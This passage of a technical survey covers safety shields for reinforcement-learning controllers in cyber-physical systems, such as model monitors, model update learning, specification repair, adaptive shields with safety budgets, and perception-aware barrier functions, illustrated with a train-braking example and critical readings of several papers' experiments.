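Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on a simulated car that follows another along a straight road. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state. After training, they ran the policy from each starting state in which a crash was avoidable. The follower could crash, fall so far behind that it lost the leading car, or hold a steady distance.

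| Simulation | Training steps | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Held steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 1,000 | Justified Speculative Control | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| Accurate model | 1,000 | Plain Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| Accurate model | 100,000 | Justified Speculative Control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model | 100,000 | Plain Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
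| Random position errors | 1,000 | Justified Speculative Control | 3 | 12,539 | 306 |
| Random position errors | 1,000 | Plain Q-learning | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |

With an accurate model, the shielded learner fell behind nearly six times as often as plain Q-learning, according to Fulton and Platzer's table, although they write that it fell behind less often. The shield mostly replaced crashes with failures to follow. The shielded learner kept a steady distance for more starting states than plain Q-learning did, but still for only 289 of 12,848, or about 2%.

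The evidence that shielding made learning more efficient is weak. Plain Q-learning is a poor baseline because it had learned very little, and after 100,000 steps it still crashed from more than 80% of starting states. The verified model permits a following car to always increase its distance from the car ahead, which is safe but useless as cruise control.

In the simulation with random position errors, the shielded policy crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, respectively. Fulton and Platzer attribute all these crashes to the injected errors. The low numbers are not good evidence for lifting the restrictions on the learner after an alarm, because a following car that nearly always drops back is usually too far from the leading car for a small position error to matter. The experiment also had no version that kept the restrictions, so it cannot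 separate the effect of speculation from that of the shield.

Fulton and Platzer also tried a variant that rewards the freed learner for reducing the distance between the observed movement and the nearest one that the model allows. This should steer the learner back towards states where the model holds and the proof applies. At a perturbation of 5%, the variant crashed from 2 starting states and the original from 3. At 25% the figures were 16 and 18, and at 50% they were 34 and 41.

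The variant did better each time, but the differences are small. If the crashes were independent, a gap as large as 34 against 41 would arise by chance about half the time. The reward could also discourage the learner from braking when a train's brakes are weak. The model predicts coasting and acceleration correctly and errs only under braking, so the learner could reduce the error by not braking.

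### An alarm that comes too late

A model monitor checks movements that have already happened, and it can test the model only under commands the controller has given. A train that has accelerated and coasted for an hour has passed 3,600 checks, none of which tested its brakes. If the brakes are weak, the monitor first raises an alarm when the train brakes. At the edge of the envelope, this is too late to prevent the 29.2 m overrun, because the shield is already braking as hard as it can.

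Mitsch and Platzer's two recovery theorems reflect this difference. If the controller monitor rejects a command, the fallback can replace it before it takes effect, and the invariant still holds afterward. If the plant deviates from the model, the corresponding theorem guarantees recovery only if the fallback takes over in the state where the deviation began, but the train has already left that state by the time the monitor detects the deviation.

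A third monitor in *ModelPlex*, the *prediction monitor*, partly closes this gap. Before each action, it tests whether a deviation of limited size could break the invariant during the next cycle. If the brakes might be 10% weaker than modeled for one second, it requires about 2 m of margin at 20 m/s, so the invariant still holds when the model monitor raises its alarm. Mitsch and Platzer emphasize that the monitor needs a bound on the deviation, because no method can guarantee safety if the real system can differ from the model without limit.

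This is enough for a disturbance that ends after the alarm. If the brakes stay weak, the invariant is also too optimistic, because the train now needs 278 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 250 m. Such a fault must be detected while there is still plenty of track. An operator could do this with a brake test. One second of full braking with a kilometre left slows the train by only 0.8 m/s and tests the part of the model on which the fallback depends.

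### Acting safely under several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) turns such tests into a learning algorithm. *Model update learning* starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. In every cycle, the algorithm removes the candidates that the last transition contradicts. The learner may then take only actions that all the remaining candidates permit.

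Suppose a train's brakes slow it at 0.8, 0.72 or 0.6 m/s², but engineers don't know which. At 20 m/s, the train needs 282.9, 312.1 or 370.5 m of clear track ahead before it may apply full power, depending on which model is right, so at first it must have 370.5 m. After a second of full braking, the models predict speeds of 19.2, 19.28 and 19.4 m/s. If accurate sensors show 19.28 m/s, only the middle model remains, and the requirement at 20 m/s falls to 312.1 m. With a less accurate speedometer, the test has to last several seconds.

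In this approach, the shield begins with the strictest combination of rules and relaxes them as it gets new evidence, so it does not need an alarm to become safe.

The safety theorem requires one candidate model to be accurate, but the algorithm doesn't have to identify which one. The accurate model's monitor accepts every real transition, so the algorithm never removes that model. Every action the learner takes must therefore pass the accurate model's controller monitor, and its safety proof covers every state the system reaches.

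Every state must also have at least one action that all remaining candidate models permit. For the train, this action is full braking. But if one model of an approaching aircraft requires a drone to climb and another requires it to descend, the drone may have no action that satisfies both.

#### Choosing experiments

If the learner never brakes, it never finds out which braking rate is right. Fulton and Platzer therefore added a version that sometimes forces an action whose result will rule out a candidate model, provided that the action is safe under every candidate. For the train, full braking is such an action, but coasting is not, because all three models predict the same result.

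The algorithm provably eliminates every wrong model eventually, with probability 1, if in every state there is, for each wrong model, a safe action that exposes it. This is a strong condition. For example, keeping the brakes on while a train stands at a platform gives no information about its braking rate.

Without the condition, an experiment can prevent a more informative one later. In Fulton and Platzer's counterexample, the controller may set a quantity x to 0 at any time, but to 1 only at the start. In the three candidate models, x stays constant, grows by 5 per second, or grows at a rate equal to its own value. If the controller sets x to 1, the models predict 1, 6 and 2.7 after one second, so the result distinguishes all three. If it sets x to 0, it can rule out growth by 5, but the other two models both predict that x stays at 0. The controller can no longer set x to 1, so it can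 never tell those two apart.

#### When the true model is missing

If the brakes actually deliver 0.5 m/s², a single test of full braking may contradict all three candidates. The theorem would not apply before or after the test. An engineer could include many more candidates, but each one can add restrictions. For example, adding a model with 0.4 m/s² braking would raise the distance initially required for full power from 370.5 to 545.6 m.

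Fulton and Platzer make it easier to prepare candidate models in advance by changing a model and its proof together. One change adds a disturbance to the equations, adjusts the controller's guards and updates the proof. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and a third learns linear equations from recorded data and generates a controller with a proof. According to *Safe AI for CPS*, the accurate model then doesn't need to be in the original set, as long as some sequence of these changes produces it. Fulton and Platzer would consider an unverified model only as a last resort, if no verified candidate is left.

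The accurate model must also stay accurate. The basic algorithm never restores a candidate, so if it eliminates the 0.6 m/s² model on dry rails and rain then reduces the braking to that rate, the train has no protection. A sensor error larger than the monitor's tolerance can also permanently eliminate the accurate model. Fulton and Platzer describe a variant that divides a journey into separate tasks and restores all the candidates whenever a task ends. Each task must end in a state that is safe under every model for the next task. They tested the variant on a simulated car that crosses an intersection and then meets a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

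#### The comparison with Justified Speculative Control

In the main experiment, an unknown factor multiplied the follower's acceleration and braking. The factor was constant within each episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps each, model update learning had no safety violations, while the older algorithm, Justified Speculative Control, crashed 204 times, or about once every five episodes. Model update learning also earned a substantially higher reward.

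This result shows how badly speculation can fail when the error is systematic. The earlier test with random position errors produced only a few crashes, but it counted the starting states from which finished policies crashed, not crashes during training. The new test also favoured model update learning, because Fulton and Platzer had prepared models for exactly this kind of error, and it does not show how the algorithm behaves when every candidate model is wrong. They also translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs do not cover the code they ran.

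### Repairing violated assumptions

Shields built from temporal logic specifications have explicit assumptions about their environment, and a program can change these assumptions while the system runs. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) does this for GR(1) specifications. These have the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees", restricted enough that a program can compute a shield from them in polynomial time.

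When a checker finds that events violate the assumptions about the environment, it pauses the agent and starts a repair. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. A second program then tests whether the system can still meet all its guarantees. If it can't, the second program produces a strategy by which the environment could force a failure, and the learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees too. The repair produces a new shield and a readable record of what changed.

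The main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two requirements contradict each other. The repair removes the assumption and requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

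In tests that violated the assumption, learners with the adaptive shield met the repaired requirements in every episode. Learners with a fixed shield, which enforced the original requirements wherever possible, never met the repaired ones, although their reward was about the same (−747 against −765). Two learners that used cost constraints instead of a shield met the repaired requirements in 1% of episodes.

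Georgescu and colleagues also tested the shield in the submarine game Seaquest, where they made oxygen run out twice as fast as assumed once it fell to 48 units. The repair dropped the requirement to reach divers at two of the depth levels but kept the rule against running out of oxygen. The adaptive shield then prevented every oxygen failure, while a fixed shield built for the original rate prevented none. A shield built in advance for the faster rate was equally safe and earned a somewhat higher reward, but the difference in reward may be due to chance because there were only five training runs.

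Their theorem guarantees that the repaired assumptions fit the observed events and that some strategy can meet the repaired guarantees, but not that those guarantees are still good enough. In the mine, the repaired specification allows the water to keep rising while methane is present, and this counts as compliance in the success rate. The choice to give up pumping rather than the methane rule also depends on a judgement about which danger is worse.

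If a train's weak brakes are first detected at the edge of the envelope, the procedure could find a consistent specification only by allowing an overrun. In Seaquest, the violation appeared while the submarine still had 48 units of oxygen, which was early enough for a useful repair.

Georgescu and colleagues also acknowledge that the repair can become a bottleneck for large specifications. A game can pause while the software searches for a repair, but a moving train needs a safe action in the meantime. The method also requires a finite, discrete description of the world. Finally, some assumptions cannot be refuted by observation. If the specification assumes that methane will eventually clear, no finite wait can prove this wrong, so the checker can only issue a warning after a long time.

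### Choosing a response to an alarm

The best response depends on how much of the model is still reliable and how much time the system has.

| Response | Where it works | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | The error is limited and the fallback still has room to act | The fallback may depend on the part of the model that failed |
| Speculation | The fallback no longer works and the learner has relevant experience | No guarantee; false alarms lift the restrictions |
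| Repair | The model is finite and there is time to compute a new shield | The repair may weaken a requirement that people need |
| Shutdown | The plant is safe at rest and can reach that state | Stopping may itself cause harm |

A fallback is the natural first response because it is immediately available. It is most useful if it works under many different models. For example, full braking remains the best action for a train with weak brakes, even when it can't prevent an overrun. A precise swerve calculated from a car's assumed tyre grip is much less reliable once the car has started to skid.

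Shutdown suits a train because it can brake to a standstill and stay there. The alarm should then stay active until engineers find the cause. If the shield cleared it after the next normal transition, the train could set off again and coast without problems until it next needed its brakes. Mitsch and Platzer advise revising the model if violations are frequent. While the train is stopped, engineers can make the revision themselves or let a repair program propose it, then check the new requirements before the train leaves.

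A drone cannot safely switch off its motors in the air, and it must stay under control to land. If a rotor fails, a verified fallback landing controller that assumes all the rotors work may make the drone spin. A learned controller trained in simulation with missing rotors may then have the best chance of landing the drone, although no proof covers its behaviour.

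## Estimating unknown dynamics while the shield is running

Model update learning needs an accurate model among its candidates, and a list of three braking rates will seldom contain the real one. An adaptive shield instead uses a range, starting with bounds wide enough to include the real value and narrowing them as it measures how the train moves. Feng and colleagues prove the envelope safe once for all values within the bounds, so nobody has to redo the proof when the bounds change.

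### One proof for a whole range of trains

In one example, the train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. θ scales every command, as a heavy load would, and φ adds a constant amount, as a constant slope would. The shield keeps a lower and an upper bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. The braking it can rely on is B times the lower bound on θ, minus the upper bound on φ.

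Suppose engineers initially know only that θ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and that φ is at most 0.1 m/s². The example train is then guaranteed at least 0.54 m/s² of braking. At 20 m/s, it needs 370 m to stop and may apply full power only if it has at least 417 m left. If measurements narrow θ to between 0.95 and 1.05 and φ to at most 0.02 m/s², these distances fall to 270 m and 305 m.

The proof requires that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. This would fail if an engineer based the invariant on the midpoint of the possible braking rates. With a range of 0.6 to 0.9 m/s², the midpoint is 0.75, and a train at 20 m/s with 280 m left counts as safe because it needs 267 m to stop. If a measurement then lowers the upper end of the range to 0.7, the midpoint falls to 0.65 and the calculated stopping distance rises to 308 m. The train would leave the envelope only because the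 bounds tightened, and the induction over control cycles would fail. An invariant based on the lowest possible rate avoids this, because tightening the range never lowers its minimum.

The guard printed in the paper for this example is unsound. It multiplies every command by the upper bound on θ, which is cautious when the train accelerates but overestimates how hard it brakes. For example, if θ is between 0.8 and 1.2, φ = 0, and a train moving at 20 m/s has 312.5 m left, the guard permits braking at 0.6 m/s². If θ is actually 0.8, one second later the train has 292.7 m left but needs 297.7 m to stop. A correct guard would use the lower bound on θ for braking commands. An attempt to prove the guard sound would have exposed the mistake. None of the paper's four case studies uses this guard.

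### Bounds that depend on where the train is

The slope changes along the line, so a single constant cannot describe it. Feng and colleagues instead model the push from the slope at position x as an unknown function f(x). They assume that the push never exceeds F, which must be less than B, and that it changes by at most k per metre. The second assumption makes f *Lipschitz continuous*, with Lipschitz constant k.

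An estimate of f at the train's current position becomes less useful as the train moves. The model therefore includes a variable y, which is an upper bound on the current push. y grows by k for every metre travelled. At each decision, the shield replaces y with a new estimate if the new one is lower.

The shield calculates the stopping distance in two steps. Suppose F is 0.3 m/s² (a 3% slope), k is 0.0002 m/s² per metre and y is 0.05 m/s². The shield first assumes the worst slope throughout, so the train would brake at 0.5 m/s² and need 400 m to stop from 20 m/s. It then uses the fact that the push can rise by at most 0.08 m/s² within 400 m, to 0.13 m/s², so the train can brake at 0.67 m/s² or more and needs only 299 m.

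### Averaging noisy readings

Suppose the sensor that measures this push has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.2 m/s², and engineers accept a probability of 10⁻⁶ that a bound is wrong. Normal noise exceeds 4.75σ with that probability, so the upper bound is the reading plus 0.95 m/s². That margin is larger than full braking, which is 0.8 m/s², so a single reading is too imprecise to use.

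Averaging n independent readings reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so 100 readings reduce the margin to 0.095 m/s². Reducing it to 0.02 m/s² would take about 2,260 readings, or 38 minutes at one per second. Lowering the error probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ increases the margin by only 26%.

On a changing slope, the readings come from different places. If the reading ωᵢ comes from position xᵢ and has weight λᵢ, with weights that add up to 1, the bound is

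```
f(x) ≤ Σ λᵢ (ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + 4.75 σ √(Σ λᵢ²)
```

Including older readings in the average reduces the last term but increases the allowance for distance. At 20 m/s the train takes one reading every 20 m. With equal weights and the k from above, the total margin is smallest, at 0.23 m/s², with about 38 readings, and rises to 0.29 m/s² with 100. Since F is 0.3 m/s², even the best average helps only where the measured push is below about 0.07 m/s².

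Estimating the scale factor θ requires readings under different commands, because readings under a single command cannot separate its effect from that of the steady push. With the same noise, one reading with the train at full power and one at full braking give a margin of 1.03 on θ, which is larger than θ itself. A hundred such pairs reduce the margin to 0.10.

### The safety budget

Every statistical bound has some probability of being wrong, and these probabilities add up. Feng and colleagues therefore give the system a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that its operators tolerate. Each statistical inference uses part of the budget, and the shield skips any inference that would exceed what remains. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stay fixed and the train can keep running safely for any length of time.

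If the total allowed probability of error is 10⁻⁶, the shield could make one inference with an error probability of 10⁻⁶, or ten with 10⁻⁷ each. Each of the ten would have a margin only 9% larger than the single inference. The number of readings usually limits the shield more than the allowed probability of error does.

A separate *inference policy* decides when to combine readings, how to weight them and how much of the budget to use. The learner can train this policy while it learns to drive. A bad inference policy wastes the budget but does not endanger the train, because the formula gives a valid bound for any weights and any amount of budget used.

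This holds only if the policy cannot see the values of the readings. If it could pick the ten lowest of 100 readings, their average would typically lie about 0.35 m/s² below the true push. Adding the margin for ten readings, 0.30 m/s², would then usually give an "upper bound" that is too low, although the formula is supposed to allow only one error in a million. Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers report only the analyses that gave the results they wanted. The inference policy therefore sees only which readings exist and where the train took them.

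The shield also discards each reading after the control cycle that used it. If a set of readings makes the slope look gentle by chance, the shield lets the train accelerate, so the train's later speed and position depend on those readings. A policy that chose weights by position could then select readings by value without seeing them. The shield may still reuse a bound it has already derived, adding k for each metre travelled since, without using any of the budget.

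### What the theorem guarantees

By the theorem, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the initial budget, regardless of the driving and inference policies. In each cycle, all the bounds are correct and the dL proof applies unless an inference has failed, and the probability that any inference ever fails is at most ε.

Besides the usual conditions on the model and the starting state, the theorem requires that the initial bounds be correct and that the noise be independent and follow the stated distribution. The probability ε covers only unlucky noise, not the chance that engineers chose the wrong k or left something out of the model.

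Engineers write the model, the bounds and the inference rules in a specification language, and a compiler turns these into proof obligations for KeYmaera X, none of which contain probabilities. For example, the engineer's only obligation for the slope is to prove that f(x) never exceeds a reading plus its noise plus k|x − xᵢ|. Of the 32 obligations in the case studies, 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

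### The four case studies

Feng and colleagues trained agents with SAC in four simulated settings. They compared an agent using the adaptive shield with one that had no shield and one whose shield kept its initial bounds. Both alternatives received the inferred bounds as inputs, so the adaptive agent had no extra information. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Case study | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield |
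|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train, irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Train, regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash in these runs. This was expected from the theorem because the simulators were built to satisfy its assumptions, so the returns are more informative. The adaptive shield recovered most of the return lost with the fixed shield, and with the robot and the aircraft it did about as well as no shield. Shielding took less than 15% of the training time in unoptimized Python.

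On the hill, the train had to stop within the last 100 m before a station, and the sensor noise was uniform instead of normal. For such noise, the shield needs a general inequality to bound the error of an average. With 20 readings and a typical allowed error probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the noise's fixed range, gives a margin of about 0.37 m/s². Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives 77 m/s². The engineers already knew that the push never exceeded 3 m/s², so the Chebyshev estimate added no information, and the agent that used it did no better than the one with the fixed shield.

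In the second case study, the train ran on a different track in every episode, so the learned inference policy had to work on unseen tracks. The table compares this policy's returns with those of fixed schedules.

| When the shield combines readings | Irregular tracks, accurate sensor | Regular tracks, noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Every step | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Every 20 steps | 8.5 | 8.7 |
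| When the learned policy decides | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Frequent small batches suit irregular tracks because old readings soon lose their value, while large batches suit noisy sensors. Feng and colleagues write that the learned policy matched the best schedule in both settings. In their table, it did slightly worse than the best schedule on irregular tracks and slightly better on regular ones, but it was the only option that did well on both.

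They also varied the budget. These are the results for regular tracks and a noisy sensor.

| Budget per episode | Return | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10.2 | 124.0 | 0.7 |
| 10⁻³ | 9.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |

Training lasted at least 4,000 episodes. For 4,000 episodes, the theorem permits an average of up to 400 crashes at a budget of 10⁻¹ and up to four at 10⁻³, so the observed crash counts are well within the guarantee. The agent does crash when the budget is large, so the limit matters in practice. Reducing the budget from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ lowered the return by only 3%.

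The robot in the third case study has to cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it doesn't know. It can detect the bridge only within 5 m and with its lamp on, and the lamp uses energy. The unknown position is part of the safety requirement, not of the robot's motion. The robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield it could never cross, because no point on the river was provably part of the bridge.

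An aircraft meets an intruder that may or may not follow the rules of ACAS X. A compliant intruder also tries to avoid a collision, so a gentle manoeuvre is enough. The aircraft receives two pieces of evidence, one from a radio call and one from the intruder's path, and each has a 10⁻⁴ probability of wrongly indicating compliance. Relying on one alone would exceed the allowed error probability of 10⁻⁷, but the probability that both are wrong is 10⁻⁸ if their errors are independent. The errors would not be independent if a pilot could confirm by radio, begin to comply and then turn the other way, because both pieces of evidence would then be wrong for the same reason.

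### Gaussian-process estimates and reachability

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from noisy samples and gives a standard deviation with each prediction. The standard deviation is small near the samples and grows with distance from them. The model uses a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two states are related.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2019) combine Gaussian process predictions with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. The Gaussian process gives a range of disturbances for each state, and the method calculates the value function for the worst disturbance in that range. The safe set can therefore grow where the system has collected data. The shield also compares new measurements with the predictions and intervenes earlier when they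 don't match.

The researchers tested the framework on a real quadrotor, which learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. When they introduced a strong disturbance during flight, the quadrotor retreated from it. Unlike the simulations of Feng and colleagues, this experiment involved a plant that did not match its model exactly. But flights with one vehicle cannot establish how often the predicted ranges are wrong.

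A range of three standard deviations contains the true value at any one state with 99.7% probability, but safety depends on every state the vehicle passes through. If the errors at 100 states were independent, the chance that at least one fell outside its range would be 24%.

Feng and colleagues object that the guarantee depends on a kernel that is nearly impossible to validate by experiment. If the kernel implies that slopes change gradually over about 500 m, and the line has an unmeasured 50 m dip, the Gaussian process will confidently predict the wrong slope in the dip. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own constant k, since readings on either side of the dip would not reveal that k is too small. However, k has a physical meaning, so a railway engineer can take it from construction standards, whereas no standard specifies a kernel.

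### Shields computed from a data set

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, compute a shield before operation from a fixed set of recorded transitions. They use *deep kernel learning*, in which a neural network transforms the states before a Gaussian process compares them. They divide the state space into cells and calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving between cells. These bounds account for the learning error, the noise and the size of the cells. An algorithm assumes the worst probabilities within the bounds and removes actions until the total risk under any remaining policy is below a limit, which they set at 5%.

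The proof requires bounded noise, independent samples and a known number B that limits how large and rough the unknown function may be, as measured by the kernel. (This B has nothing to do with braking.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction error at a state x is at most

```
s(x) √(B² − γ) + √(½ λ(x) ln(2/δ))
```

where s(x) is the predicted standard deviation, λ(x) depends on the noise bound, and γ is a correction calculated for the data set. If B is too small, the calculated error is too small as well, and the shield may permit unsafe actions.

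The theory also assumes the kernel is fixed in advance, but the network that shapes it is trained on data. In a two-dimensional test, Reed and Lahijanian trained the network on all 1,000 samples for each action and used 100 samples to make predictions. If those 100 were among the 1,000, the same noise affected both the kernel and the predictions, and the error bound does not account for that dependence.

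In that test, a million simulated runs of 1,000 steps each produced no violation. Reed and Lahijanian also ran a harder test on an Earth-observing satellite with 35 possible actions and six state variables, including battery power and rotation rates. They used 125,000 simulated samples per action and 51,450 cells. Computing the transition ranges took 17 hours, and computing the shield took less than five minutes.

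In 59.6% of the cells, the satellite's shield guarantees safety, but only for the next two one-minute steps. In another 20.4%, no action has a guarantee. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety for all time, the algorithm found no safe action anywhere. In simulation, all 1,000 shielded satellites survived ten orbits under a random policy, and all 1,000 unshielded ones failed. The shield is clearly useful, but the proof does not cover the satellites' survival over ten orbits.

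In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set of states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee weakens over longer runs. If N is 60 one-second steps and ε is 1%, an hour contains 60 such periods, so the guaranteed probability of staying inside the set for the whole hour is only about 55% (0.99⁶⁰).

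Hashimoto and colleagues' method assumes a *linear MDP*, in which the transition probabilities are weighted sums of unknown components, with weights that a known formula calculates from the state and action. This is a strong restriction. For example, if the formula interpolates between grid points at 19 and 20 m/s, a fully braking train at 19.5 m/s would have an equal chance of slowing to 18.2 or 19.2 m/s in the model, while a real train would slow to 18.7 m/s. They describe the assumption as a compromise that makes the problem tractable and do not claim that it describes physical systems.

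The statistical guarantee applies to a set fixed beforehand, and it requires an independent data set for each of the N steps of the backward calculation. In practice, the shield would use the same data to search for the set, and would repeat the search as more data arrived. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is only a practical template without a further proof. Feng and colleagues avoid the problem of reusing data by discarding readings after they are used.

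### Which assumptions data can test

Each method replaces the exact model with weaker assumptions. Data can refute most of them but confirm few.

| Method | Assumptions in place of an exact model | What data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive shield | Noise distribution; independent readings; limits such as F and k | The typical size of the noise, but not its rare extremes; that k is too small, but not that it is large enough |
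| Gaussian process with reachability | The kernel | Wrong predictions where the system has been, nothing about places it has not visited |
| Deep kernel learning | The kernel; the limit B; bounded noise; independent samples | That B or the noise bound is too small, but not that either is large enough |
| Invariant sets for linear MDPs | The formula for the weights; its smoothness constant; independent data sets | Poor predictions on new data |

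The assumed noise distribution is hard to check against a budget of 10⁻⁶ because the events that matter almost never appear in a test. Engineers would need about three million readings, all with noise at or below 0.95 m/s², to confirm directly with 95% confidence that the noise exceeds that level at most once in a million readings. Collecting them at one per second would take about 35 days.

Small errors in the assumption can also have large effects. Suppose the sensor always reads 0.05 m/s² too low. With 100 readings and a margin of 0.095 m/s², the probability that the bound is wrong rises from one in a million to about 1.2%. With 10,000 readings, the margin shrinks to 0.0095 m/s² and the bound is almost certainly wrong. More data makes the result worse because averaging removes random noise but not a constant error. Correlated noise also makes a wrong bound more likely. If the noise changes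 only every ten seconds, 100 readings contain as much information as ten, and the probability of a wrong bound is about 7%. Engineers can look for both faults by calibrating the sensor against a better one.

All these methods also assume that the dynamics do not change in ways the model leaves out. In the example with θ and φ, the shield only tightens its bounds, so it cannot become more cautious again when rain follows dry weather. The basic form of model update learning has the same limitation.

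Engineers can reset the bounds before every trip, which protects against slow brake wear. They can also assume that the braking rate changes over time at a limited rate, so that old measurements gradually become less useful, as they do on the changing slope. But a train that leaves a dry tunnel in heavy rain can lose much of its braking within a second. If the model allows such a sudden change, the shield can infer almost nothing about the track outside from measurements in the tunnel, and it has to rely on the fixed worst-case bound.

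## Shields that rely on cameras and estimated states

The envelope is a condition on the train's true position and speed, but the shield receives only measured values. Suppose the position estimate lags 10 m behind the true position. Under the learned controller, the train coasts at 20 m/s until the estimate shows 250 m left, which is exactly the stopping distance, and the shield then applies full braking. The train actually has 240 m left, so it overruns by 10 m. This happens even though the equations of motion are correct, the brakes deliver their full 0.8 m/s² and the proof is valid, because the shield checked the estimated position instead of the true one.

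Errors in measured speed also affect the stopping distance. If the speedometer shows 20 m/s when the train is moving at 20.5 m/s, the train needs 262.7 m to stop instead of 250 m.

A model monitor does not catch the constant position error because it checks only the change in position between two readings. If both readings are 10 m too low, that change is still correct.

### Adding the sensor error to the envelope

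If engineers can prove a limit on the sensor error, the shield can assume the worst state within that limit. Suppose the position may be wrong by up to 10 m and the speed by up to 0.5 m/s. When the speedometer shows 20 m/s, the shield must assume 20.5 m/s and 10 m less track, so full power requires a measured distance of 306.4 m instead of 282.9 m. The induction over control cycles still works because every accepted action is safe in all the possible states, including the true one. Full braking remains a valid fallback.

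For a conventional sensor, the limit on error comes from physics and calibration. A train that estimates its position by counting wheel turns might be wrong by up to 2% of the distance travelled since the last trackside beacon, or 10 m after 500 m. This limit can fail when wheels slide under braking, because they turn too slowly for the train's speed and the estimate falls behind the true position. Slippery rails can therefore weaken the brakes and, at the same time, make the train seem to have more room to stop than it does.

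A camera makes the problem harder. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) discusses a car that must halt at a stop sign. The car's guard for acceleration is the train's guard in a different notation, with the sign's position in place of e. No sensor measures that position directly, so the car has to find the sign in an image. A proof that assumes the sign is at position m does not cover this step.

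### Shielding a set of possible states

Sometimes one reading is consistent with several quite different states, and the shield has to use earlier readings to narrow them down. The standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compute a shield over sets of states. The shield tracks the set of states the system could be in. After each action, it computes every state that could follow and removes those that could not have produced the new observation. It allows an action only if, from every set that could result, some policy is certain to avoid the bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1.

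The shield needs one action that is safe in every state in the set, and there may be none even when each state has a safe action of its own. For example, an aircraft on a taxiway must steer right if it is near the left edge and left if it is near the right edge. If the estimate allows both positions, no single action is safe in both. The train does not have this problem because full braking is safe everywhere in the envelope.

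The method requires a model of which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. If the only requirement is to avoid bad states, the model can include transitions that never happen. The main obstacle is the number of sets, since a grid of 36 cells has about 69 billion subsets. Carr and colleagues computed all their shields within a few minutes using a solver for logical formulas.

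The shields were tested on six small grid tasks, such as reaching a goal while avoiding robots that are visible only at close range. The table gives the average number of episodes with a violation across the six tasks, for a learner trained for 5,000 episodes.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
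| Phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Phasing the shield out worked far better than removing it at once, but only the permanent shield prevented every violation.

Shielding also made learning faster in most tasks. In one task, an unshielded agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47, so the shielded learner received rewards much earlier. In another task, the shield hardly helped because it rarely blocked anything and the collisions it prevented were already very unlikely. In that task, a random agent reached the goal in 8% of episodes with the shield and about 1% without it.

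Carr and colleagues also gave some learners the list of possible states but no shield. The list improved learning less than the shield did, and those learners still made unsafe choices.

### Barrier functions for uncertain measurements

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build the measurement error into the barrier condition. Their shield evaluates the condition at the estimated state but requires a surplus, which grows in proportion to the error bound ε:

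```
ḣ(x̂, u) − ε (c₁ + c₂‖u‖) ≥ −α h(x̂)
```

Here x̂ is the estimated state, u is the command, and c₁ and c₂ measure how sharply the terms of the condition can change between nearby states. Larger commands need a larger surplus because an error in the state also causes an error in the command's predicted effect. If the condition can be met for every estimate that may arise in the safe set, the true state stays safe for any estimation error up to ε.

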